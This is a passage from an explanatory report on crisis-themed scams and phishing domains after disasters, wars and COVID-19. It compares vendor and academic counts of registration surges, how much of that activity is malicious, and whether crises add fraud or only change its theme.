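# Crisis-themed scams: what past surges predict about AI-written phishing in emergencies, and whether timing can reveal it

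## What is a crisis-themed scam, and what traces does it leave?

A crisis-themed scam is a fraud or phishing attempt whose story refers to a current emergency, such as a hurricane, an earthquake, a war or an epidemic. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords, card numbers or other private details, usually through a message that leads to a false web page. The lure is the message or page that persuades the victim. *Scammers race to cash in on Venezuelan earthquake disaster* (Cluley, 2026) traces the pattern through Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Language models can now write fluent lures at very little cost.

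After Hurricane Lowell did significant damage on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September 2026, the state's Department of the Attorney General warned residents on 16 September about fraudulent charities and crowdfunding campaigns, dishonest repair contractors, and people posing as government agencies or relief organisations (full text in Maui Now's *Department of the Attorney General warns public to be alert for scams*, 2026). The department advised donors to trace where a donation link leads and to ask who finally receives the money. It did not name any scammers or say how many victims there were. Officials often issue such warnings as a precaution, so a large number of warnings is poor evidence of a large number of scams. Georgia's attorney general, for example, issued his on 9 October, ahead of Hurricane Isaias, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *State of Georgia warns of price gouging, scams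 ahead of Isaias* (2026).

### What the scams ask for

False charity appeals ask for donations. After Hurricane Lala in August 2026, people across Hawaiʻi started crowdfunding campaigns, and the attorney general's charities division asked donors to check them before giving, according to Maui Now's *Department of the Attorney General urges donors to verify charities* (2026). New York's attorney general issued the same advice in November 2026 after a single building collapsed in Brooklyn, according to *James warns of charity scams targeting donations for Brooklyn collapse victims* (2026). Forbes México's *EU refuerza alertas por estafas ligadas con donaciones a Venezuela* (2026) cites data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that put Americans' losses to charity scams at about $200 million a year, including scams unrelated to disasters.

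A fake charity with its own website leaves a public trail from the day its owner registers the domain name, but a fake appeal on a crowdfunding platform leaves almost none because its page sits at the platform's long-established address. Only the platform's operator knows who opened the page and which bank account collects the money.

Impersonators mostly target survivors. They pose as an aid agency or an insurer and ask for the identity and bank details that a real claim would need. Florida's Division of Emergency Management posted examples in October 2026 (Vaughan, *Beware of storm recovery scams*, 2026). The pool of targets can be large. By early September 2026, tens of thousands of people in Indiana had applied for state assistance after a disaster declaration (Thorp, *'We are going after you.' Rokita warns scammers*, 2026). Some impersonators build websites. Others call or text, and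 the evidence stays with the phone company.

Fake shops offer goods that an emergency makes scarce, such as masks or generators, and ship nothing. They leave plenty of traces because they need a website and a way to take payment. They also return quickly after a takedown, as *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes for online shopping fraud in general.

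In contractor fraud, someone comes to the door, takes a deposit for a new roof and disappears, or starts the work and abandons it. Nolan and Gopal (2026), in *How to Protect Yourself From Disaster Scams*, call contracting fraud and misconduct rampant after storms and fires. Their article shows a survivor's house in Lahaina, the Maui town that burned in 2023, where reconstruction was still at a standstill in July 2026. Contractor fraud leaves contracts, licence complaints and court files, which may surface years after the event. Thorp reports that Indiana's attorney general has already gone to court over alleged wrongdoing after the disaster in his state, but a researcher who watched only the internet could miss such cases.

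Password thieves and malware gangs use emergencies to get people to click on links. A link may promise an evacuation map or a list of the missing, but it leads to a page that imitates a sign-in form or installs malicious software. The criminals can reuse most of the operation from one news story to the next. In DomainTools' *How Domains are the Eye of the Cyber Hurricane* (2017), an analyst looked up who had registered a domain name promising relief after Hurricane Irma. The same registrant had recently bought two names that referred to a cyberattack on the credit bureau Equifax, and security tools had flagged both for phishing.

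Internet records thus cover only part of the problem. According to *Oregon expert warns of scams targeting wildfire relief* (2026), a 2024 Census Bureau survey found that more than three-quarters of disaster survivors encountered a possible scam within a month, but these encounters may not have involved a website. Even online fraud can leave little trace. Cluley notes that a few years after the 2011 Japanese tsunami, fraudsters were telling strangers about dead businessmen and their unclaimed millions, a scam that can be run by email without a web page.

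### One campaign, step by step

An earthquake gives a clear starting time for scams that exploit it, such as fake relief pages. After a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, the data firm WhoisXML API found 212 new site names referring to it within five days and none in the three days before. Hurricanes have no such clear start because their names come from lists that repeat every six years, so people can register matching site names long before a storm. DomainTools found in 2017 that the .com addresses made of "hurricane" plus a listed name were on average more than 13 years old.

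The thief first needs a domain name, the readable address of a website. The part after the last dot, such as .com or .org, is the top-level domain, and one organisation, the registry, keeps the master list for each. Customers buy names from registrars, retailers that pass the order to the registry. Names under some top-level domains cost as little as a dollar, according to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), which followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months. The registration record holds the moment of creation, the registrar and usually some contact details. Anyone can look it up, typically soon after the purchase, through the public service WHOIS or its successor RDAP. Owners can hide their identity, though, and 93% of the Venezuelan names showed no individual contact. Privacy law sometimes hides the date as well, and Lim and colleagues got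 a registration time from these two services for only 62.4% of their domains.

A lookup helps only someone who already knows the name. To find new names, defenders use the zone file, the registry's list of active names under its ending. ABTdomain (2026), in *June 2026 Domain Lifecycle Intelligence*, counted about 288,000 new names a day across the generic endings it monitors. The .com registry refreshes its working copy about once a minute, but outsiders get only a daily snapshot through a service of ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. Most country endings do not take part in that service. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 1% of the new names it detected by other means were active so briefly that no daily snapshot caught them. Two large registrars told the researchers that such names are mostly malicious, and that the usual reasons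 for early removal include abuse and credit-card fraud.

The scammer then gets a security certificate, a small file that lets a browser encrypt its connection to the site. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain, but does not check whether the applicant is honest. Authorities publish new certificates in certificate logs, which anyone can follow live. Sommese and colleagues watched these logs for three months from November 2023. They found 42% of new names there before the daily snapshot listed them, half of those within 45 minutes of registration. The logs are probably the fastest free view of new domains, but an incomplete one, because the other 58% had no certificate that early. They also mostly reveal when a domain appears, and little about whether it is used for phishing. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*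 (2026) reports that in Denmark's .dk, about 94% of certificates for phishing domains and 95% of those for ordinary, little-visited domains had lifetimes in the same bracket, around 90 days.

The page also needs a server, which a scammer can rent or get by breaking into someone else's website. Lim and colleagues classed 66.1% of their phishing domains as maliciously registered and the rest as compromised sites. A compromised site's domain may be many years old, so its registration date doesn't help identify the scam. Anyone can immediately look up the numerical address of a domain's server in public DNS records, but the address is seldom evidence of a scam. Of the phishing domains whose hosting they analysed, 96.6% were on Amazon's cloud, which also hosts a vast number of honest sites. Only the hosting company can see the customer's account and payment.

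Then the thief sends the lure by email, text message or social media post. Mail providers immediately have the sending time, sender and link for every copy that passes through them. The public has none of this data until a recipient forwards a copy to someone who collects them. Even those copies are hard to use when the link redirects, because the address in the message differs from the address of the page.

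Victims' visits to a phishing page are normally visible only to whoever runs the server. But many phishing pages load logos and scripts directly from the company they imitate, so that company's own servers receive a request each time a victim opens the page. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, worked with a large financial firm to track these requests from October 2018 to September 2019 and recorded 4.8 million victims. The average campaign took 21 hours from its first victim to its last, and the largest tenth of attacks drew 89% of all victims. These figures cover one heavily targeted brand some years ago, and the method detected 39.1% of the known phishing hosts aimed at it. It would have missed a false relief page that copied no company's logo.

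Eventually a victim, a bank or an automated scanner reports the page, and its address goes onto a blocklist, a shared list of addresses reported as malicious that browsers, mail filters and networks check. All major browsers check one by default. Phishers delay the listing by cloaking, or showing harmless content to any visitor that looks like a security scanner. In the data of Oest and colleagues, detection came on average nine hours after the first victim, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. Only 37.73% of victim traffic arrived after detection.

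Lim and colleagues report a much longer delay, a median of 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains, but they counted from the purchase of the name, which a thief may leave idle for weeks, while Oest's team counted from the first victim. A warning based on registration could come during any idle time, before anyone loses money. Blocklists also miss many domains. Sommese and colleagues checked 42,358 domains that had existed for less than a day against ten blocklists. Only 5% ever appeared on one, and 94% of those appeared after the domain was already gone, so a clean blocklist record is weak evidence that a short-lived domain was harmless.

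The last step is takedown, when the registrar cancels the name or the host removes the page. A cancelled name drops out of the next daily zone file, so anyone with access to the file can see that it is gone. Lim and colleagues put the average wait between blocklisting and cancellation at 11.5 days. A campaign of the length Oest's team measured would have ended long before then. A thief who buys a replacement name leaves a new set of traces.

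### How to judge an alarm

Whether any of these traces can give a scam away is a question about error rates, and an example from a factory shows the terms. A plant runs 10,000 glass jars past a scanner, and 100 of them have a crack. The base rate of cracks, meaning how common they are before anyone looks at the scanner, is 1%. The scanner raises an alarm on 90 of the 100 cracked jars, so its recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm, is 90%. It also raises an alarm on 495 of the 9,900 sound jars, which makes a false positive rate of 5%. That gives 585 alarms in all, of which 90 are real. Precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be real, is 90/585, or about 15%. In general:

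precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a worse plant, where 1,000 of the 10,000 jars have cracks, the same scanner raises 900 true alarms and 450 false ones. Its precision rises to 67%, although the scanner is no better. For domains, the base rate is the share of new names that are malicious. Each honest relief site that goes up after a disaster lowers that share, as an extra sound jar would in the plant.

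### Two separate questions

The same records can help answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the surges that followed past emergencies predict a surge after the next one, when AI may write the lures. For this question, each past emergency is roughly one observation, however many domains it produced, and scammers' tools have changed between emergencies. The second is how much more likely a domain is to be fraudulent if it was registered, for example, the day after an earthquake. For this question, every domain is an observation, and researchers have thousands of them.

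Even if surges in crisis-themed domain registrations are predictable, their timing may not separate scams from legitimate sites, because honest volunteers could account for most of the registrations. SC Media's *New websites referencing Venezuela earthquake pose online risks* (2026) notes that many of the Venezuelan domains may belong to legitimate organisations. Timing may also expose scammers outside a crisis, for example when a gang buys several hundred domains in one batch during a month with no disaster.

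## How fast do crisis-themed domains appear, and how many are malicious?

After a sudden disaster, people start registering crisis-themed domains within hours, and registrations usually peak within days. In a slower emergency, such as an epidemic or a war, the peak comes after weeks. The share of these domains that is malicious is much less certain. Studies that require strong evidence of phishing or malware find it for roughly 2% to 4% of names or live sites, while studies with looser criteria report 24% to 64%. Neither range covers fake charities and fake shops well, because most of the underlying lists record only phishing and malware.

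### From the event to the peak

The Venezuelan earthquake has the clearest timeline. *Venezuela Earthquake Relief*, a donors' guide, dates the shocks to the evening of 24 June 2026. The first matching domain names in WhoisXML API's data date from the same day, so their buyers acted within hours. Cluley, who relays the firm's figures, reports that 105 of the 212 names date from 25 June and that registrations tapered off over the next three days. ABTdomain, which also sells domain data, made its own count. *June 2026 Domain Lifecycle Intelligence* shows new names containing "venezuela" rising from about seven a day before the earthquake to 185 on 25 June. Both counts come from vendors, but the two firms used different methods and found the same peak day. Even on that day, the names made up only about 6 in every 10,000 new domains.

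Wildfires set off a similar rush. *Predicting Cyber Fraud Through Real-World Events*, by Stemler and Fetterman, analysed 213 million domain registrations from 2023 to mid-2025 for Splunk, a data-analysis company owned by Cisco. It tagged names whose words suggested natural disasters, cryptocurrency or finance, and the disaster names averaged 313 a day. When the Palisades Fire broke out in Los Angeles in January 2025, registrations of names about the fire and relief rose within hours of the first evacuation alerts. January had more disaster names than any other month in the data. The paper also compared the vocabulary of each month, giving extra weight to words that were common in one month and rare in others. On this measure, "wildfire", "firestorm" and "rebuild" became prominent between December and January.

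Stemler and Fetterman describe the surge as attackers mobilising, but they count every name that matched, which would include a neighbourhood's real relief page as well as a fake one. BforeAI, a security company that sells early warnings about malicious domains, published a much smaller count for the same fires. Its *Threat Research Report* covers 119 names from 8 to 13 January. Local disasters can produce fewer still. BforeAI's *Advisory* (2025) dated only 13 new registrations to the week when the Texas floods of July 2025 first made headlines.

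Wars produce longer surges in registrations. *Characterizing Event-themed Malicious Web Campaigns* (Mia, Pritom and colleagues, 2025) covers all 18,321 domain names in DomainTools' data that contained "Ukraine" or "Ukrainian" and were registered between 25 February and 25 July 2022. More than a thousand were registered in the first week after Russia's invasion, and daily registrations declined after the first month. DomainTools' *Threat Monitoring Newly Created Ukraine-Related Domain Names* also shows a sudden jump at the start of the conflict. Infoblox's *Newly Observed Domains and the Ukraine War* identifies the tenth week of the year, about two weeks after the invasion, as the most significant period. Its numbers were falling by the end of March and settled slightly above the prewar level from April.

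Registrations of COVID-19 domains took longer to peak because the emergency built up over weeks. In *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names*, Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues (2021) searched 98.9 million new domains for the strings "covid" and "corona". After they removed names with an older creation date, 166,825 remained from late December 2019 to late September 2020. Registrations peaked around March 2020, about a month before the first worldwide peak in reported infections. The researchers concluded that people had anticipated the demand for such names. Foresight may explain less of the lead than that suggests, because testing was scarce that spring and official case numbers lagged behind the epidemic, while news of the epidemic spread before the virus did.

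Lloyd's (2021) report for ICANN, *Registrations Related to COVID-19*, covered a longer period with a wider list of words and found 323,956 names from January 2020 to August 2021. The busiest day was 4 April 2020, with 5,543. Monthly totals fell from 88,537 in April to 50,389 in May and 23,952 in June, and Lloyd concludes that volumes came down to near-background levels after three months. The steep part of the surge had ended by then, but July 2020 still brought 26,652 names, more than four times the 5,979 of July 2021.

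Lloyd's peak probably comes a little late. His other totals imply only about 24,500 names for January, February and March 2020 combined, against 88,537 for April alone, while other data sets peak in March. *Data-Driven Characterization and Detection of COVID-19 Themed Malicious Websites* (Pritom, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2021) used lists from two trackers, DomainTools and the scanning service CheckPhish, which peaked on 20 and 25 March. ICANN's records for the first weeks may be incomplete because it set up its project in response to early reports of pandemic phishing.

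A long emergency can also set off several bursts of registrations, each using different words. In Lloyd's data, domain names containing "vaccine" began to climb in November 2020, dipped around Christmas and peaked in mid-January 2021, long after the main wave had passed. Names containing "corona" declined throughout that period, so a search for that word alone would have missed the new burst.

Domain buyers can sometimes see a political crisis coming. On 2 January 2026 the United States began a military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. BforeAI's *Threat Advisory* (2026) lists as suspicious 829 related domains registered from 1 December to 12 January. People registered 110 of them in December and 546 from 3 to 5 January. Some of the December names already mentioned a war in Venezuela. People registered these from 17 to 23 December, just after American strikes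 on boats that Washington accused of smuggling drugs.

Iran-themed domains appeared in stages as the crisis developed. BforeAI's *Malicious Infrastructure Campaigns* (2026) lists 580 from 1 December 2025 to 15 January 2026, a period of protests and rising tension. War-themed registrations then nearly stopped, with one on 30 January and another on 10 February. From 28 February, when the conflict escalated, the firm found 42 more by its March update. A conflict that develops this way has no single start date from which to measure how quickly domains appear.

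### Why two counts of one event differ

Three vendor counts for the Venezuelan earthquake differ by a factor of nearly four. WhoisXML API counted 212 names over five days. ABTdomain's *This week in domain intelligence* (2026) found 282 in the week of 22 to 28 June, up from 21 the week before. ABTdomain's monthly report gives 818 for all of June.

Most of the gap probably comes from the words each source searched for. WhoisXML API kept names that refer to the earthquake. ABTdomain counted every name that contains the country's name, which includes travel agencies and political sites but misses a relief page called only "earthquake help" in Spanish. Nearly 80% of the 818 names appeared in the last six days of June. At the usual seven a day, about 200 would have appeared that month without any disaster, so the earthquake added something like 600.

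The weekly figure of 282 is smaller because it covers only .com names made up entirely of letters, which excludes names with hyphens or digits. The monthly count covers 26 endings, and 22.6% of its names were under .org, which charities favour. The choice of endings matters even more when a study leaves out country endings. Lloyd used only the zone files of generic endings. Kawaoka's team used a database with some 1,600 endings, but its pandemic names included only four country endings. Among the Ukrainian names that Mia and colleagues studied, Germany's .de was one of the three most common endings, so a count like ICANN's would have missed a large group.

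Broad word lists have the opposite fault, because they catch names unrelated to the emergency. Lloyd's list includes "mask", "virus" and "payment", which he acknowledges have other uses. When Kawaoka and colleagues checked matching names from before the pandemic, most concerned the Californian city of Coronado. BforeAI's Iranian data contain a family of names beginning with "chaoziran", registered under more than 30 endings. The word contains "iran", but it is Chinese for "supernatural", written in Latin script. BforeAI thinks the group may belong to a foreign commercial operation. In its Venezuelan data, one of the most frequent keywords is "venezia", the Italian name for Venice.

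Studies also differ in what they count. One registered domain can hold hundreds of pages, so a list of malicious web addresses can grow much faster than a list of domains. Lloyd gives this as one reason his abuse figures are lower than those in the press. It may also help explain why the lists from the two trackers studied by Pritom and colleagues differ. On their busiest days, CheckPhish listed 18,495 sites and DomainTools listed 3,981. By mid-May 2020, each list had well over 100,000 sites, but only 67,419 sites, about 30% of the combined total, appeared on both.

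BforeAI's advisory on the Texas floods reports over 70 suspicious or malicious domains within ten days of the flooding, but its summary lists 45 suspicious registrations. It also reports that owners had updated 46 domains since January 2025, months before the floods, so many of the names cannot have been a reaction to them. At least one example was a page on a free hosting service, with no registration of its own. The figure to compare with other surges is therefore the 13 names from the first week.

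### The share with evidence of phishing or malware

Lloyd's study describes its procedure most fully. His team looked up each new pandemic-related domain name in four public sources of phishing and malware reports, including VirusTotal, which checks a web address with dozens of security scanners. If the evidence was missing or weak, the team repeated the search every seven days for up to four weeks. It then distinguished between names with any report and names with several independent reports or one high-confidence report. Lloyd did not accept scores from machine-learning systems as direct evidence, because nobody outside the company can check how they were produced. He also warns that threat feeds copy from each other, which can make one observation look like several.

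Of 210,939 names, 12,860 (6.1%) were reachable and had at least one report, and 3,791 (1.8%) met the stricter standard. These shares cover registrations from May 2020 onwards, so they leave out the roughly 113,000 names from January to April, including the peak. If phishers were most active early on, the share for the whole pandemic would be higher. They may have been, since "corona" was most popular at the beginning, and Lloyd found that "corona" and "virus" ranked higher among the reported names than among all names. Lloyd suggests that this may reflect a time when scanners were flagging more registrations.

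Kawaoka and colleagues reached a similar figure by a different method. Of their 166,825 names, 77,333 led to a working website. They submitted a random sample of 10,000 of those sites to VirusTotal, and at least one scanner flagged 6,362 of them, or 64%. But a single scanner flagged 6,256 of these, nearly all for phishing. The researchers could not tell whether it was right, and suspected that it simply reacted to words such as "corona" in the name, a rule that would also block hospitals and testing centres. When they required at least two scanners to agree, 357 sites remained, or 3.6%.

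That is a share of live sites. If every name without a working site was harmless, the share of all registered names would be about 1.7%, close to Lloyd's stricter figure. Lloyd also cites a similar study that found two or more VirusTotal detections for 2.6% of its domains. The agreement is reassuring, but all three studies relied at least partly on VirusTotal, so they would all miss any type of scam that its scanners miss.

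By contrast, Pritom's team treated every site on the CheckPhish and DomainTools lists as malicious. The combined list had 221,921 entries by 15 May 2020, more than all the domains, malicious and harmless, that Kawaoka's team had found by late September using two search terms. Part of the difference arises because the trackers used more terms, including "mask" and "quarantine". But a list that long almost certainly includes many harmless sites, so it cannot be used to estimate how much crime there was.

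### Sorting websites without knowing the answers

Right after an emergency begins, nobody has a list of confirmed scams to train a detection program on. Mia and colleagues therefore tried clustering, which groups items by similarity without being told which are good or bad. They did this in hindsight, sorting only the 2,118 of their 18,321 Ukrainian names that still had a live website by 2024.

The researchers described each website by 34 features. Some came from the domain name, such as its length, hyphens and words like "help" or "donate". Others came from the domain ending, such as its price and a score for how often criminals abuse it. The rest came from the page and the registration record, such as the size of the home page, the number of links and the presence of a PayPal link. After dropping six features that largely duplicated others, the researchers ran four clustering algorithms.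 Measures of how well the groups separated pointed to three groups, with some disagreement for one algorithm. The researchers then assigned each website to the group that most of the algorithms chose.

One group of 388 websites stood out because their home pages averaged 2.57 kilobytes and had no links to other sites, and 90.7% of the websites had a single page. Mia's team looked up every website in IPQS, a commercial reputation service, and called a site malicious if IPQS gave it at least one of four kinds of warning and a risk score of at least 75 out of 100. In the group of 388, 67.5% were malicious, compared with 11.6% and 19.8% in the other two groups and 24% across all the live sites.

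These percentages depend on weak ground truth, the answers researchers check a method against. Nearly all the warnings were for "suspicious" sites, the vaguest category. Of the 388 sites in the small group, 307 had that warning, five had one for spamming, and none had one for malware or phishing. VirusTotal had no record of about two-thirds of the sites in each group. Its scanners marked 3.4% of the sites as malicious in the small group and one other, and 3.0% in the third, so by that measure the groups hardly differ. Mia's team preferred IPQS because VirusTotal had records of so few sites, but they also found malicious sites that IPQS had missed.

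The researchers examined 50 websites from each group by hand. They found problems with 38 in the small group, compared with 8 and 17 in the others, including parked domains, unfinished sites and sites that seemed to have been hacked. Eleven of the 38 were scams, mostly false appeals for donations and cryptocurrency schemes. They identified no scams in one of the other groups and two in the remaining one, plus a site that the browser marked as not secure. The small group therefore probably contained more scams than the others, but 11 in 50 is 22%, far below 67.5%.

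The clustering may have identified unfinished websites more than dishonest ones. A scammer in a hurry and someone who buys a domain name and loses interest both build a single thin page. The reputation service may also weigh some of the features that shaped the groups, such as a cheap domain ending, which would make the match partly circular. The team reports that a program trained on the groups could assign new sites to them with 99% accuracy, but this confirms only that the groups have clear boundaries, not that the program can recognise a scam.

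After two years, 88% of the sites had disappeared, and Mia and colleagues infer that a large portion of the malicious ones had been taken down. But volunteers and speculators also let names lapse, and domain registrations often last only one year. The 2,118 remaining sites could therefore include a higher or lower share of malicious ones than the sites a donor would have met in March 2022.

### Are crisis-themed names riskier than ordinary ones?

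The shares above mean little without a comparison. Of the researchers cited here, only Stemler and Fetterman applied one definition of fraud to both disaster names and all new names. They classified 24.26% of disaster names as fraudulent, averaged over the whole period, compared with 23.10% of all new names. The rate was highest for cryptocurrency names, at 26.86%, and was 23.69% for other financial names. At 313 a day, the disaster group contains some 280,000 names, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of about 1.2 percentage points, but the definition of fraud is a bigger concern.

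Stemler and Fetterman called a domain fraudulent if its server's address had a record of hosting malware, domains that malware generates automatically, or servers that control infected computers. Unrelated websites often share an address, so if one customer ever spread malware from it, every other domain there is also counted as fraudulent. Stemler and Fetterman acknowledge that this probably inflates the rate.

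In an invented example, 2% of all new names are malicious, and 21.5% of the honest ones share an address with a past offender. The method then labels 23.1% of new names malicious (2% plus 21.5% of the remaining 98%). If disaster names are malicious just as often, but their owners use cheap shared hosting slightly more, so that 22.7% of the honest ones share a tainted address, the method labels 24.2% of them malicious. The whole gap in the Splunk study could have arisen this way, without any additional scams. The method also misses fake charity pages that spread no malware and sit on a clean address.

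Estimates for domains in general vary just as widely. Rose and Aaron (2026) wrote to ICANN's board that security providers had already put 10% of all generic domains registered in 2025 on blocklists. After allowing for later listings and related domains, they estimated that bad actors had registered perhaps 20%, or 16.8 million names. WhoisXML API's *Global Domain Activity Trends Seen in Q1 2026*, a vendor count, classifies more than 6.7 million of 26.5 million new names, about a quarter, as registered with malicious intent. Lloyd's figures of 1.8% to 6.1% are lower, but Lloyd looked only for phishing and malware, stopped checking each name after about four weeks, and studied other years. The available evidence doesn't show that new domains with a crisis word in the name are much more likely to be malicious than other new domains.

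BforeAI's counts don't show how many crisis-themed domains are malicious, because the firm doesn't state its criteria for calling a name suspicious. In its table on the Los Angeles fires, BforeAI comments that names about insurance claims and clean-up crews "might" host phishing or fake businesses, but a real law firm or building company could have bought such a name. The table below therefore lists a malicious share only where someone checked the names against outside evidence.

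| Event and source | First registrations | Peak | Decay | Count | Share with evidence of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Lloyd | Early 2020 | 5,543 on 4 April 2020 | 50,389 in May, 23,952 in June | 323,956 by August 2021 | 1.8% to 6.1%, for names from May 2020 on |
| COVID-19, Kawaoka and colleagues | From late December 2019 | Around March 2020 | Steady daily rate afterwards | 166,825 by September 2020 | 3.6% of sampled live sites with two scanners, 64% with one |
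| COVID-19, Pritom and colleagues (two trackers) | Lists start in February 2020 | 20 or 25 March 2020 | About 1,000 a day by early May | 221,921 by mid-May 2020 | Not measured: whole lists assumed malicious |
| Ukraine war, Mia and colleagues | Over 1,000 in the first week | Within the first month | Declining after the first month | 18,321 in five months | 24% of 2,118 sites still live in 2024 |
| Los Angeles fires, BforeAI (vendor) | By 8 January 2025 | Not given | Not given | 119 in six days | Not measured |
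| Texas floods, BforeAI (vendor) | 13 in the first week | Not given | Not given | 45 or over 70 | Under 10% on blocklists |
| Iran, BforeAI (vendor) | Before the escalation | New surge from 28 February 2026 | Sparse in early February | 580 by mid-January, then 42 on the war | Not measured |
| Capture of Maduro, BforeAI (vendor) | December 2025, before the event | 546 on 3 to 5 January 2026 | Not given | 829 in six weeks | Not measured |
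| Venezuelan earthquake, WhoisXML API through Cluley (vendor) | Same day | 105 on 25 June 2026 | Tapered over three days | 212 in five days | Not measured |
| Venezuelan earthquake, *June 2026 Domain Lifecycle Intelligence* (vendor) | Within a day | 185 on 25 June 2026 | Not given | 818 in June, about 200 of them usual | Not measured |

### What the other names are for

Many crisis-themed domains never become a real website. Of the 10,000 live pandemic sites that Kawaoka's team sampled, 21.4% were parked domains, 14% showed only the default page of newly installed software, and 22.7% returned an error or an empty page. The remaining 4,188 had some content. Three evaluators sorted a random 1,000 of these by hand, and at least two of them agreed on 90% of the sites. About 71% dealt with the pandemic, most often with health information, and the others were unrelated, empty or hard to classify.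 These figures suggest that about 30% of the live sites, or one in seven of all the registered names, offered pandemic-related content. The evaluators sorted sites by topic and did not check whether they were honest, so a fraudulent face mask shop would have been classified the same way as a legitimate one.

Speculators account for part of the rest. They register names they expect other people to want, then resell them or earn money from ads on the parked page. The practice is much older than the pandemic. In *Understanding domain registration abuses* (2010), Coull, White and colleagues derived rules for "hot" topics from popular Google searches and applied them to all .com registrations during eight months of 2008. Kawaoka and colleagues mention that a registrar applied for a patent in the same year on a method for generating domain names related to current events, and they suspect that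 many names in their own data, such as "covid" followed by a year, were speculative purchases.

The amount of speculation seems to depend on the kind of news. According to ABTdomain's figures for June 2026, owners put only 3.3% of "venezuela" names up for sale when they registered them, compared with 9% of names containing "fable", which surged after the launch of an AI model. BforeAI reports that over 60% of its suspicious names about the capture of Maduro were for sale, parked or under construction. The two firms used different measures, but a political upheaval with oil fields at stake could plausibly attract more resellers than an earthquake. Holding a name for resale is not fraud, but a speculator may sell it to a scammer, and a domain keeps its original registration date when it changes hands.

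A parked domain can also go live at any time, and some do so repeatedly. Mia and colleagues checked their Ukrainian sites in late 2023 and again in spring 2024. Between the checks, 193 sites went from parked to live and 263 went from live to parked. Only 22 were parked both times. The researchers suspect that owners were trying to avoid detection or that hackers had taken over the sites, but expired registrations and changes of owner could produce the same pattern.

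A missing flag is weak evidence that a site is honest. Lloyd lists several ways his procedure could miss a malicious domain. The owner might not use it until after the four weeks of checking, or a registrar might remove it between two checks. The harmful page might sit deeper in the site than the home page. Cloaking might show the harmful page only to visitors from a certain country or to mobile phone users. His team had independent confirmation of a few cloaked sites but could not say how common they were.

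The largest omission is fraud, because ICANN's project covers only phishing and malware. When Lloyd's team found a site selling masks or hand sanitiser, it did not check whether the goods existed. A scammer can collect donations without a fake sign-in page or malware. DomainTools' *Scams and Malicious Domains Emerging from Breaking News* (2025) examined websites that appeared after the Los Angeles fires, an earthquake in Myanmar and other widely reported events. The most common scams involved meme coins, cryptocurrency tokens based on a joke or a news story. The promoters wait until enough people have bought, then sell their own holdings, and the price collapses. Fake donation pages were the next most common, and some used the American Red Cross's name. Cluley reports that some new sites also asked for Bitcoin after the Venezuelan earthquake, with no proof that it would reach any victims.

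A low rate of blocklisting could therefore mean that the lists miss malicious domains or that many suspicious domains aren't malicious. BforeAI found that blocklists and major threat feeds had picked up less than 10% of its suspicious names about the Texas floods, and it treats this as a failure of the lists. But its examples include a shop selling "Pray for Texas" shirts and a name that seems to advertise a flood lawyer, both of which may be tasteless but legal. Deciding between the two explanations would require finding out who received the money, and none of these studies traced the payments.

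## Does a crisis add fraud, or only change its theme?

A burst of crisis-themed scams does not necessarily mean more fraud. A gang that sends fake parcel notices one week can send fake relief appeals the next, using the same servers and mailing list. This is called displacement, where themed scams rise but total fraud does not. The best data come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when phishing gangs mostly put new wording on old operations, which fits displacement. But the number of victims and reported fraud also rose, and pandemic themes explain only a small part of either increase. The evidence for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes is much thinner.

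### The case for displacement

In June 2020 Microsoft described how pandemic-themed attacks had developed, using data from its security products, which scan email, sign-ins and computers around the world. The attacks were rare in early February, then rose eleven-fold in the week after the World Health Organization named the disease COVID-19 on 11 February. They peaked in the first half of March, and by the end of that month every country had seen at least one.

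Pandemic-themed attacks surged, but from such a low base that they stayed below 2% of all the attacks Microsoft saw each month. Worldwide malware detections did not change significantly. Microsoft concluded that known attackers had added new lures to malware and servers they already had, and that the themed attacks appeared to come "at the cost of other attacks". In an April 2020 post, it had already called the trend "a changing of lures, not a surge in attacks". At that time, about 60,000 malicious messages a day, out of millions, carried a pandemic-related attachment or link. The operators of Trickbot and Emotet, two established malware families, were among those who had switched to pandemic lures.

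A flat total is weak evidence that themed attacks replaced other attacks when the themed share is this small. Even if every themed attack had been an extra one, the total would have risen by only about 2%, which ordinary monthly swings could easily hide. The small share does show that themed attacks added at most about 2% to the total. The claim that they replaced other attacks rests mainly on the reused malware and servers, which are better evidence, although a gang can also send more mail through the servers it has.

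Microsoft also compared the timing of the themed attacks with local news. In the United Kingdom, the attacks fell in late March, rose again when the prime minister went into intensive care, and then levelled off at about 3,500 a day. In South Korea, they climbed to a new peak around 23 May, as the country was restoring some civic life, and Microsoft had no explanation yet. Changing the story takes little effort, so attackers plausibly choose lures to match the news. But spring 2020 had so much news that almost any peak would have fallen close to some event.

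These counts cover what Microsoft's products can detect, mostly malware, phishing messages and harmful links. They leave out fake mask shops, false charity appeals and scam phone calls, so the case for displacement applies only to phishing and malware gangs.

### More victims on the same number of sites

Counts of attacks don't show how many people each attack fooled. Bitaab, Cho and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Scam Pandemic*. They collected pandemic-related domain names, security certificates, news reports, official warnings and posts from two criminal forums for January to April 2020. They also took 3.2 million reported phishing addresses, going back to June 2019, from two clearinghouses, and saved the source code of 49,306 phishing pages. A large, unnamed financial organisation supplied 387,251 phishing emails that its users had reported, along with data on victims' visits to phishing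 sites.

The researchers counted victims using the method of Oest's team, which relies on the requests that fake pages send to the servers of the company they imitate. They searched the organisation's logs for these requests, removed harmless ones, and matched the rest with known phishing addresses. They then merged repeated requests so that each victim's session counted once. The resulting count covers people who reached a known phishing page, whatever its theme, and were very probably fooled by it.

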